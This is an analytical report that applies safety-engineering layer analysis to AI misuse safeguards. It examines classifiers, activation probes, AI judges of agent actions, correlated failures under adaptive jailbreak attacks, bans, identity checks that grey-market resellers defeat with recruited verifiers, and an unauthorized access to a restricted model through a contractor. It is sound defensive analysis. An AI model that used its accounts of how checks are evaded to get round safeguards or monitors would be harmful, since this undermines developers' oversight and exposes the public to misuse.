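Anthropic chose to accept many more false alarms for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely benign, and calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, compared with the 0.05% of traffic that the earlier system refused. Users can tolerate this partly because they get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Since each false alarm disrupts users less, the developer can accept more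 of them and miss less harm.

Fable 5 blocked almost all biology at launch, and the complaints led Anthropic to revise its safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The company may have given up little protection if the classifier got better at telling such research from benign requests. But an analyst needs the miss rate before and after the change to judge this, because "generally" could mean a PFD of 0.1 or 0.001.

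The fix for the Amazon bypass was a stricter classifier. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Classifiers that only alert a reviewer can be far more sensitive. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess the safety of each of its own conversations just after responding. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten times the limit in the January paper, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they can't show how much harm both missed.

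### Which parts are independent?

Anthropic's 2025 input and output classifiers could each block a request, as two layers should. But Anthropic trained both on the same constitution and on examples generated by the same process. If the constitution left out a dangerous technique, neither classifier would have learned to block it. Anthropic also built both from its own language models, one from Claude Haiku 3.5 and the other from a smaller internal model. The attacks that led Anthropic to drop this design got past both classifiers. An analyst should therefore count such a pair as one layer unless somebody has measured how often both miss the same attack.

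A probe on the main model's activations may miss the same dangerous requests that refusal training misses. If a request is worded so that the model doesn't recognise the danger, the model won't refuse, and its activations may contain nothing unusual for the probe to find. The probe and refusal training therefore shouldn't count as two layers without evidence that they fail independently. Another Constitutional Classifier labelled the probe's training examples, so the probe may also have learned some of that classifier's mistakes.

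Anthropic argues that activations are harder to manipulate than a model's final output, and its researchers found that the probe and the separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did. That is a good reason to combine the two, but the final system still provides one layer because it averages their scores and relies on the probe to escalate. Self-assessment seems the least independent of all, because the model judges a conversation it has just taken part in. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

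The remaining criteria are easier to apply. The classifiers are specific to certain harms, and Anthropic publishes a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers cover. The list excludes fraud and scams that don't involve malware, so those classifiers earn no credit in a scenario about such scams. Coverage also changes between model versions. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 allows users at every access level to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so an analyst who had credited the classifiers with preventing this would have to remove that credit.

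A PFD also has to account for failures in everything around the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. Only a test of the complete system would find such a bug.

### How much credit?

A credit of 10 for the whole classifier system seems justified against ordinary users and moderately capable automated attacks in a domain the developer has trained for. The two measurements closest to what LOPA requires gave about 20 for the 2025 system and 11 for Fable 5, and both round to 10. The Fable 5 figure is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing two different models and includes any difference in their refusals. The tests with fixed prompts suggest a credit nearer 100, but only against people who copy old jailbreaks without adapting them.

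An analyst can multiply this figure by the credit for refusal training only if the tester measured the classifiers on requests that the model would have answered. The 2025 test did this, but the Fable 5 test did not, so its 5% is best treated as the combined result for refusals and classifiers.

The classifiers deserve no fixed credit against a skilled team with several days to spare. They slow the team down and make it send requests that the developer can notice, and a fast repair limits how long any one method works. Anthropic has said it will begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms one of the most severe jailbreaks, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. For this kind of attacker, it would be more useful to publish the time from discovery to repair than the number of failed queries.

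## Do AI safeguards fail independently of one another?

Anthropic's 2025 test measured refusal training and classifiers together, but developers more often test each safeguard separately. An analyst who multiplies those results assumes that a request which gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other harmful request to get past the next.

### What correlation does to the credit

Suppose one safeguard misses a fraction p₁ of harmful requests and another misses p₂. The joint miss rate, the share that both let through, is

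joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The second term is the covariance from Littlewood and Strigini's formula for two intrusion detectors, written in terms of ρ, the correlation between the safeguards' misses. LOPA leaves this term out, which is correct only if ρ is zero.

If two safeguards each miss one request in ten, LOPA treats them as independent and multiplies their miss rates, giving a joint miss rate of 0.01. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of AI models that judged the same actions. If the two safeguards' misses had that correlation, the joint miss rate would be 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or about 0.049, and the pair's risk reduction factor would fall from 100 to about 20.

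| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 36 |
| 0.43 | 0.049 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 10 |

The same correlation reduces the credit by a larger factor when the layers are better. If each layer misses only one request in 100, a correlation of 0.43 reduces the credit from 10,000 to about 230. The second term accounts for correlated failures, as the beta factor does for valves and sensors.

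Even when only the individual miss rates are known, the joint miss rate can't be higher than the smaller of the two. Suppose a model answers 3% of harmful requests, as Astra did on OpenAI's dual-use biology test, and a classifier tested separately misses 10%. Multiplying gives 0.3%, for a credit of about 330. But if the classifier misses every request that the model answers, the joint miss rate is 3% and the classifier adds nothing. The correlation ρ can't reach 1 when the two miss rates differ, so a correlation that looks moderate may be the highest possible. In this worst case, it is only 0.53.

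All of this applies when one working layer is enough to prevent the harm. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a service robot that is safe only if the checks on its instructions, surroundings and movements all hold. When each check holds 90% of the time, all three hold 73% of the time if they are independent, but 90% of the time if they always fail together. Correlated failures therefore help in this case, as they do for the two stages of Anthropic's classifier cascade.

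### Shared difficulty and shared mechanism

Safety engineers have long hoped to avoid shared software failures by having separate teams write programs for the same task. Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether such programs fail independently and found that they did not. Eckhardt and Lee had shown a year earlier that programs can fail together simply because some cases are harder than others, even if the teams work independently. Yang cites both results as a reason not to infer a shared flaw whenever two safeguards miss the same case.

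The mathematics is short. Let q be the chance that a safeguard misses a particular request, and suppose q is the same for two safeguards that are independent on any given request. Then

joint miss rate = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

For example, suppose two safeguards have nothing in common except the requests they receive, and one harmful request in five is hard. Each safeguard catches every easy request and misses half of the hard ones, so it misses 10% overall. Both safeguards miss the same request 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of the time, which is five times the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates and corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 between their misses.

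What a developer should do about shared misses depends on their cause, even though the cause makes no difference to the joint miss rate. If two classifiers misclassify the same phrasing because they came from the same base model, the developer can replace one of them. If they both miss a dangerous biology question because it looks exactly like coursework, a third classifier will probably miss it too, and the developer may need information about the user instead. An attacker can also send only the hard requests, which reduces the credit in the example from 20 to 4.

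### Fixed rules and AI judges

An AI agent can delete a database or publish a password with a single command, so developers often check each action before it runs. Yang tested five such checks on 1,119 actions, including 560 that they should have blocked. One was the rule filter from Yang's own AgentTrust system, which compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns. The other four used language models as judges, namely GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude.

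Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did (29 actions). The rule filter missed 13.4%. Only 1.3% got past both the filter and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each result into a number of equivalent layers:

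n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. If two layers are independent, n is 2. If they always miss the same cases, n is 1, or slightly more when their miss rates differ. For the two judges above, n is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3.

| Combination | Correlation of misses | Equivalent layers | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.33 to 0.60 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
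| Rule filter and one judge | −0.03 to 0.05 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Four judges | | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule filter and four judges | | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The four judges together therefore gave less protection than two independent layers would have. Nineteen dangerous actions got past all four judges. Adding the rule filter reduced this number to two, which is too few for a precise estimate.

Using judges from different companies helped very little. Yang also tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions. Together, it and GPT-5.5 were equivalent to 1.26 layers, no better than two Claude models. Using different kinds of check seems to matter more than using different suppliers, and Anthropic's results with a probe and a separate classifier also suggest this.

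A check's individual accuracy also poorly predicted how much it added to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule filter's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the combinations of three judges already stopped every additional action these rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions when used alone, yet it caught a few that three judges had missed.

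The table counts an action as missed if a check only sent it to a human for review. GPT-5.5 escalated actions this way far more often than the others. Its miss rate is 1.4% if review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't, so its credit is either about 70 or about 10. Yang found that changing how reviews are counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. LOPA handles the same problem with alarms by crediting the alarm and the operator's response together. An AI developer could likewise credit a check and its human review together, if somebody reads the escalated cases in time.

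Yang doesn't claim that the rule filter and the judges are independent. Before collecting the new Claude verdicts, Yang decided to count two checks as close enough to independent if one check missing an action changed the odds of the other missing it by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs met this standard. For the filter and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from a threefold decrease in the odds to a tenfold increase.

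The rule filter also did much worse on unfamiliar material, missing 53% of dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and other areas outside its scope, compared with about 6% in the two sets its developers had used to tune or correct it. On 558 risky shell scripts from another research team, every check missed more than half, and the misses of the filter-and-judge pairs were about midway between complete overlap and independence. The near-independence in the main results may therefore depend on the filter being reasonably good at the task.

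Yang also could not establish why the judges miss the same actions. Estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other checks Yang used to measure each action's difficulty and on how Yang counted review. Attempts to disguise a command don't seem to explain the shared misses, because disguised actions got past two judges at once less often than undisguised ones, although there were very few such cases.

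The overall pattern held when Yang repeated the tests with fixed model versions. Individual miss rates changed greatly (Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21), but the misses of any two judges still overlapped heavily, and the rule filter's misses still overlapped little with any judge's.

The most serious limitation for misuse is that nobody was trying to beat the checks. Yang took the actions from fixed collections, and warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The filter's PFD would then be 1, even if the measured correlation was near zero, and the combined credit for the filter and a judge would fall from about 80 to the judge's 10 or less.

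### Seven safeguards under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around two small open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, and used adaptive attackers to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The strongest safeguard was a guard model, a separate classifier that reads both prompts and responses. The others were two probes on the main model's activations, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that sends the model several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote.

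They distinguish three quantities that researchers easily confuse.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Are the same harmful requests vulnerable? | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts adapted to it |
| Do the safeguards miss the same prompt? | Send identical prompts to all of them |
| How often does the whole stack fail? | Attack all the safeguards together |

The correlation formula requires knowing whether the same prompt gets past both safeguards. An attacker might get the same forbidden recipe past each safeguard with a different prompt, even if neither prompt gets past both. The safeguards would then look perfectly correlated when their failures are compared by recipe, but perfectly complementary when compared by prompt.

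Most of the results come from Vicuna, which refuses relatively little. Without safeguards, an automated search got harmful answers to 74% of the requests. Repeated runs of the same attack on unprotected Vicuna had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other, because some requests are easier to get Vicuna to answer. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards separately, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, leaving out the guard model. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded the baseline average, but by at most 0.026, and the baseline varied by 0.094 from one pair of runs to another. These correlations are therefore not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

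The correlation of about 0.6 is too high to show that the safeguards are independent. It doesn't identify a shared mechanism either, because the correlation is just as high without any safeguards. Adjusting for how readily unprotected Vicuna answered each request reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. The authors had expected the common dependence on Vicuna to explain why the safeguards failed together, but they concede that their data don't require that explanation. The remaining correlation could also come from the way the benchmark was put together or from errors by the AI model that graded the answers.

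The guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11 with the other six. It let through just 3% of attacks, and a safeguard that fails so rarely has a low correlation with nearly any other, so these figures are not evidence of diversity.

On identical prompts, one text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so the user got Vicuna's own answer in both cases. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. The thresholds for all four had seemed reasonable, since they were set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but the safeguards stopped almost none of these prompts, which came from an adaptive search. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison, which would immediately reveal safeguards that block almost nothing.

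The third test, of the whole stack, shows that multiplying failure rates can greatly underestimate how many requests get through. The six safeguards other than the guard model each let through between 65% and 75% of requests when attacked one at a time. Multiplying the six rates gives 14%, but the six together let through 57%. Most of the error comes from counting Vicuna's own resistance six times, since each rate already includes it. Counting it once, and crediting each safeguard only with the additional requests it blocks, gives about 62%.

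Alotaibi and Ahmed make a different prediction by counting the requests that got past all six safeguards in separate attacks. That gives 47%, and they attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions among the safeguards. Chance probably explains a good part of it. A search that fails on a request may succeed when repeated, so requiring six separate searches to succeed will give too low a number even if the safeguards do nothing. The two text filters blocked almost no prompts, yet they show a similar gap. Together they let through 72% of requests, while only 65% got past both in separate attacks.

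Interactions between safeguards clearly increased false alarms. Vicuna refused 8% of harmless requests with no safeguards, 39% with the worst single safeguard, and 83% with all seven together. The refusals with all seven included 23 of the 100 harmless requests that no safeguard refused by itself. Adding the six other safeguards to the guard model reduced successful attacks from 3% to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On this evidence, a developer would do better to use the guard model alone.

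However, the guard model's result depended heavily on the attacker. In a second set of attacks, another language model read Vicuna's replies and revised its own prompts in response, making about one-thirtieth as many attempts. It succeeded 22% of the time against unprotected Vicuna and 19% of the time against Vicuna with the guard model. The guard model therefore reduced successful attacks by a factor of about 25 in the first test but barely reduced them in the second. The comparison is a little unfair to the guard model because attacks on each safeguard started from prompts produced by the attack on unprotected Vicuna, but that can't account for most of the difference between the two tests.

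Llama 2 resisted attacks much better, which made correlation nearly impossible to measure. Only about 15 of the 100 requests succeeded without safeguards, so a few different outcomes could change the result. After two runs, the data seemed to confirm the findings from Vicuna, but after a third run they no longer did.

The same difficulty would be worse for a current commercial model. Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023, and most of the safeguards tested on them were weak. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only where safeguards fail fairly often, whereas a developer wants to claim credit for safeguards that rarely fail. Their distinction between the three quantities applies to any stack of safeguards, but their numbers shouldn't be used for a stack like Astra's.

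### Can separate training make safeguards independent?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine which methods of aligning AI systems, or making them behave as intended, would fail under the same conditions. They point out that ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They then consider seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model pretending to be aligned during training.

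Three of the methods are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions could defeat all three, largely because each method adjusts a pretrained model in much the same way. By contrast, they find that having AI systems debate each other and directly editing a model's internal representations share only one weakness, which is that both depend on the model carrying over what it learned in training to new situations.

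These judgements are theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They concern a model's own behaviour more than filters against misuse. Two methods vulnerable to the same condition won't necessarily fail on the same occasion, so an analyst can't calculate a correlation from the table. It is more useful as a list of possible common causes to look for.

OpenAI tries to remove one such cause. It trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers and later detection systems, and says it does this "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible because a training mistake that weakens the model's refusals should leave the classifiers unaffected. When an early variant's refusals failed, the production safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra still worked.

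Separately trained safeguards can still have a lot in common. Astra's safeguards all reflect OpenAI's view of which biological threats matter, just as Anthropic's two 2025 classifiers shared one constitution. The activation classifiers can't be fully separate from Astra because they read its internal activations, and OpenAI has to retrain and retune them for each model. They may therefore miss the same disguised requests that Astra fails to refuse.

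The safety reasoner that makes the final decision to block is a separate language model, which should help more. But Bensalem and colleagues expect some correlation even between different language models, because developers train them on much of the same text. The University of York raises a similar concern about common cause failure when one model guards another, and Yang's results with judges from several companies support the expectation of correlation. Separate training also can't make an ambiguous request clearer, so a question that could come from either a vaccine researcher or a weapons developer is hard for every safeguard that sees only the text.

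OpenAI described the safeguards for GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, as "more than the sum of its parts". That may be true, but to show it, OpenAI would have to test the safeguards separately and together on the same requests. OpenAI scores Astra's refusals without the classifiers and evaluates its monitoring system separately, and those two averages can't be used to calculate how often both fail. The company could send the same harmful requests to Astra without classifiers and to the classifiers alone, then count the requests that get past both. It would have to repeat the test with attackers who adapt to all the safeguards together, because a low joint miss rate on a fixed set of requests doesn't show whether someone can find requests that both safeguards miss.

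## What credit do access controls and usage policies deserve?

Refusal training and classifiers both depend on what a user writes, so both can miss a dangerous request that looks like ordinary work. Information about the user might help in those cases. Developers often group four measures that use such information, although the measures act at different points in a scenario.

| Measure | Reduces the number of attempts | Blocks an attempt | Acts after an attempt |
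|---|---|---|---|
| Written usage policy | Among people who follow rules | No | Gives the developer grounds for a ban |
| Identity verification | If it puts people off | If the person needs a verified account and fails the check | Helps investigators trace the user |
| Account suspension | Slightly, as a deterrent | Only later ones from the same account | Yes |
| Trusted access | By limiting who can use the strongest capabilities | If the person is outside the programme | The developer can withdraw it |

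In LOPA, analysts account for a reduction in attempts in the initiating frequency. An analyst who assumes that fewer people will try because the developer checks identities can't also count the people who were deterred as blocked by the check.

### Usage policies

A usage policy lists what customers may not do. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for security professionals, even the company's most trusted users may not engage in extortion, denial-of-service attacks or election interference. OpenAI forbids its trusted users to resell their access or to test systems without the owner's permission.

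These rules don't stop anyone willing to break them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies trained their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. They generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic's terms prohibited this and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

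A policy therefore has a PFD of 1 and earns no credit, just as a depot gets none for a cross-check that nobody carries out. It is still worth writing because law-abiding companies will follow it, and because it defines what people should look for when they train a classifier or review a suspicious account.

### Bans and the sensor behind them

OpenAI reviews an account more closely once it reaches a set level of risk in the company's monitoring systems. Most of this review is automatic, but sometimes a person takes part. OpenAI may then add monitoring, restrict what the account can do, suggest that the user apply for trusted access or, in the most worrying cases, ban the account.

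A ban of this kind depends on the same monitors that block individual responses. If a jailbreak gets past the monitors without raising a flag, the system neither blocks the response nor bans the user. King likewise counted two reactor trips as one layer because they shared temperature sensors. An analyst should therefore treat the classifier and the bans it triggers as one layer with two ways of responding.

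The ban can still improve that layer by limiting retries. In the earlier example, where each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, a ban after three tries helped a good deal, but only against someone who couldn't open another account.

| Accounts available | Total attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.89 |

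With seven accounts, the ban only causes delay, and the value of that delay depends on what else the developer does with the time. The companies in the distillation case had far more accounts. They bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and Anthropic reports that a new account replaced each one it banned. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account.

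That case probably makes bans look weaker than they would be against someone seeking help with a weapon. Most of the distillation prompts were harmless individually, so Anthropic had to find the campaigns from patterns across many accounts. The customers were also companies with money to spend, and they needed millions of answers. A lone attacker needs fewer accounts but may not know where to get them.

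Bans are more useful when the harm takes many steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor flags one harmful request in ten. It would rarely block a single answer, but someone who needs 30 answers would have a 96% chance of triggering at least one flag (1 − 0.9³⁰), and a reviewer who then reads the whole conversation may recognise the harmful purpose. OpenAI relies partly on this in biology, where it expects a novice to need repeated help.

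A developer can't ban everyone after one flag, though. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 1,000, a customer with 1,000 harmless exchanges has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. The calculation for the attacker also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being noticed, which is false if a jailbreak hides all 30 requests.

Some bans don't depend on reading the text. Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns partly through internet addresses, shared payment methods and reports from other companies that had seen the same customers. A ban based on such evidence could count as independent of the classifiers, because rewording a prompt doesn't change the customer's internet address or payment method. To earn credit, however, the ban would have to come before the harm, and nobody has published how often that happens.

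Another weakness arises when a business builds a product on a model and serves thousands of people through one account. OpenAI says these businesses can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the rest. If a business leaves the identifier out, OpenAI has to choose between banning the whole product and leaving the attacker alone.

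For most scenarios, it is best to give bans no separate credit. The analyst can instead estimate how many attempts a person will get before running out of accounts, then use the classifiers' PFD for that number of attempts.

### Identity checks

That estimate depends on how hard it is to open a new account. For ordinary use it is fairly easy, since Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing checks only "for a few use cases". Those checks require a government identity document and may also require a live selfie.

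Resellers have already found ways around these checks. Tom's Hardware describes Zilan Qian's research on the grey market for Claude in China, where suppliers have recruited people in lower-income countries to complete the verification in person. The document and the face are both real, but someone else uses the account. Other suppliers divide one $200 monthly subscription among dozens of users. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a division of labour that includes account farms and brokers who create false credentials.

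Most customers of this market seem to want cheap or otherwise unavailable access to a good model, so its size is a poor guide to the number of dangerous users. The market matters here because it lets people pay to evade the controls. Qian compares it with an earlier trade in iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, which sold for under $30 each. If a verified account cost about as much, the seven accounts in the table would cost around $200.

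Developers check trusted users more carefully. To join OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity programme, an individual must prove their identity and log in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check connects a real person to the account, and the key makes it hard for a thief to use the account later.

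| How an attacker gets the account | Identity check | Security key |
|---|---|---|
| Applies under an invented name | Often stops it | No effect |
| Steals someone's password | No effect | Usually stops it |
| Rents or borrows it from a willing owner | No effect | Makes sharing less convenient |
| Applies honestly and has a real job in security | No effect | No effect |

The last row is the hardest to deal with. An employee of a real penetration testing company, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission, should pass every check because everything in the application is true. OpenAI's threat model for trusted users includes both compromised accounts and work outside the approved scope.

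Verification can also go wrong for ordinary reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individuals. The company didn't say whether it had approved people it should have rejected. In a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported that they had access for more than a month before a second check found them ineligible. The second check may have wrongly rejected an honest researcher. If the first check was the mistaken one, an ineligible user had relaxed safeguards for more than a month.

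Login security requirements have also changed over time. OpenAI told existing individual members to set up a physical key by September 1, 2026, then moved the deadline to October 1. An analyst who relied on the first announcement would have credited the key a month too early. OpenAI lets organisations attest instead that their own login systems resist phishing. Such a statement may well be accurate, but it does not test those systems.

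Repeated applications raise the same problem as repeated prompts. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed check, except for people affected by a fault of its own. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If one false application in ten succeeded at random, someone who applied every week for a year would almost certainly get in. A reviewer would presumably notice the same applicant long before that, but might not connect applications made under different names.

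### How trusted access relaxes other layers

Trusted access exists because a security team needs some of the help that an attacker wants. To write a good patch, for example, the team may first need a proof of concept, which demonstrates that someone could exploit the flaw. The developer therefore relaxes some safeguards for people it has vetted.

OpenAI's tests of Daybreak Blue, the lower of the programme's two levels, show the size of the change. The figures give the share of tasks each model completed.

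| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Carry out a simulated attack (cyber red teaming) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

These results are good news for defenders, as OpenAI says. But if an attacker used the same account for the same exploit tasks, and every completed task counted as a failure of the safeguards, their credit would fall from about 42 to 1.1. The figure of 42 is too generous because nobody in this test was trying to evade the safeguards, while the 1.1 doesn't depend on evasion because a person with this level of access can get exploits by asking for them.

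Refusals and classifiers may be quite independent for a standard account and still fail together here, because one approval relaxes both. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) likewise lists "reduced blocking classifiers" among the benefits for verified professionals. In LOPA terms, the approval is a common cause. If a fraction f of attackers have a trusted account, then

overall miss rate = (1 − f) × standard miss rate + f × relaxed miss rate

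Suppose the standard safeguards let through 1% of harmful requests and the relaxed ones let through 90%.

| Attackers with a trusted account | Overall miss rate | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.019 | 53 |
| 5% | 0.055 | 18 |
| 10% | 0.099 | 10 |

When one attacker in twenty has a trusted account, more than four fifths of the successful requests come through trusted accounts. Improving the standard classifiers would hardly help, because even perfect ones would raise the credit to only about 22. The developer would do better to improve the vetting.

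The real fraction is unknown and surely depends on the scenario. Someone who wants to vandalise a school's website probably won't apply for trusted access or buy an account that has it, but a foreign intelligence service might consider either worth the effort.

OpenAI has been more cautious with Astra than the test results alone would suggest. It released the model with full safeguards, both to the public and to the limited set of organisations that first got access through Daybreak. According to the company's guide to the programme, Daybreak Blue users in November 2026 still had standard safeguards on Astra, although they got reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and some other models. OpenAI reserves reduced refusals on Astra for Daybreak Red, which requires stronger verification and doesn't accept applications from individuals. Blue users could therefore use the configuration behind the 90%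 figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the one OpenAI tested to get the 92% figure for Astra.

### What still applies to trusted users

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test that covered a much wider range of offensive work. OpenAI still monitors trusted users, blocks the highest-risk kinds of help and can withdraw access. Trusted users also have to turn on the reduced refusals after approval. This protects against accidents, such as exposing the less restricted model to a company's customers, but an intruder who controls the account can turn on the reduced refusals as easily as its owner can.

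Anthropic relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards for approved users, so an approved penetration tester gets no extra help with biology. This limits the damage from a bad approval to one kind of scenario. The programme has had three levels since October 2026.

| Level | Who can apply | Maximum users | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Identity and a description of their security work |
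| Red Team Access | Organisations | 75 | Evidence such as accreditation, certified staff or past test reports |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | 25 | Authority to test critical systems, and work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |

Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules. For example, if an organisation that uses the API exceeds its limit on users, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. This enforcement is easy to audit. For other requirements, including background checks on staff and control over their devices, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own statement. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. For the organisations it exempts, a later investigator may have much less to examine.

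Monitoring is probably less effective among trusted users than among everyone else. Writing an exploit is suspicious from an anonymous account but routine for a red team. The difference between a lawful test and a crime may be a signed contract that is not in the classifier's input. Anthropic requires red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but a dishonest customer can falsely confirm this. An analyst shouldn't apply a monitor's PFD for ordinary traffic to trusted users.

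### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used much stricter access control for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally. In April 2026 it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access in June for about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements first.

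Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. The restriction was therefore the main protection against misuse by outsiders. In theory it was a very good one, because someone without a connection to one of these organisations couldn't send the model any prompt, however well worded.

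Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they were a small group on a private Discord channel who got in through a contractor's environment. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that leaked information about the company helped the group find the model. They were still using it when the story came out about two weeks later, though apparently not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

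The group went around the vetting of the partners, which doesn't seem to have been at fault, much as someone can defeat a sound relief valve by shutting the isolation valve beside it. A PFD for access control therefore has to account for every contractor and test system through which a person could reach the model. One breach makes a very low PFD hard to defend, though it doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many groups tried. The two weeks also matter because, with few other safeguards in place, an attacker's opportunity lasts until somebody notices.

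Access control of this kind still deserves some credit, because it excluded nearly everyone, including the many people who might have misused the model casually, and no attack is known to have followed from the breach. A credit of 10 seems reasonable against outsiders with no inside contact, and it could well be higher. It deserves none in a scenario that begins with a dishonest employee or contractor, because that person already has access.

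### Verification by a separate body

A developer that vets its own customers has an interest in approving them. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is convenient for applicants but leaves little time to investigate them. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares these access programmes with the "know your customer" rules for banks. Banks must establish who a customer is before opening an account, and American law made them liable for what malicious customers did with the money. Helton points out that a bank couldn't escape liability by choosing not to investigate. Developers could face a similar duty, which would at least make careless approval expensive.

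A separate verifier would also be more independent in the LOPA sense. It would examine documents, registries and employers, so a method that defeats a classifier wouldn't help anyone get past the verifier. If it served several developers, it could also notice when someone banned by one company applied to another, which no developer can easily do alone. Anthropic suggested in its announcement of Project Glasswing that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such large cybersecurity projects, but it didn't propose that the body approve users.

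Current access controls are only partly separate from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a company called Persona to check identities, but OpenAI decides what access to grant in its own programme. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, which comes closer to an outside decision but covers only the smallest and most sensitive group.

Because both companies use Persona, anyone who can fool it may be able to get verified by both, so an analyst who studies attacks across the industry can't treat the two checks as independent. A single official body would concentrate that risk further, but it might make up for this by checking more thoroughly and by sharing what it learned from each fraud with every developer at once.

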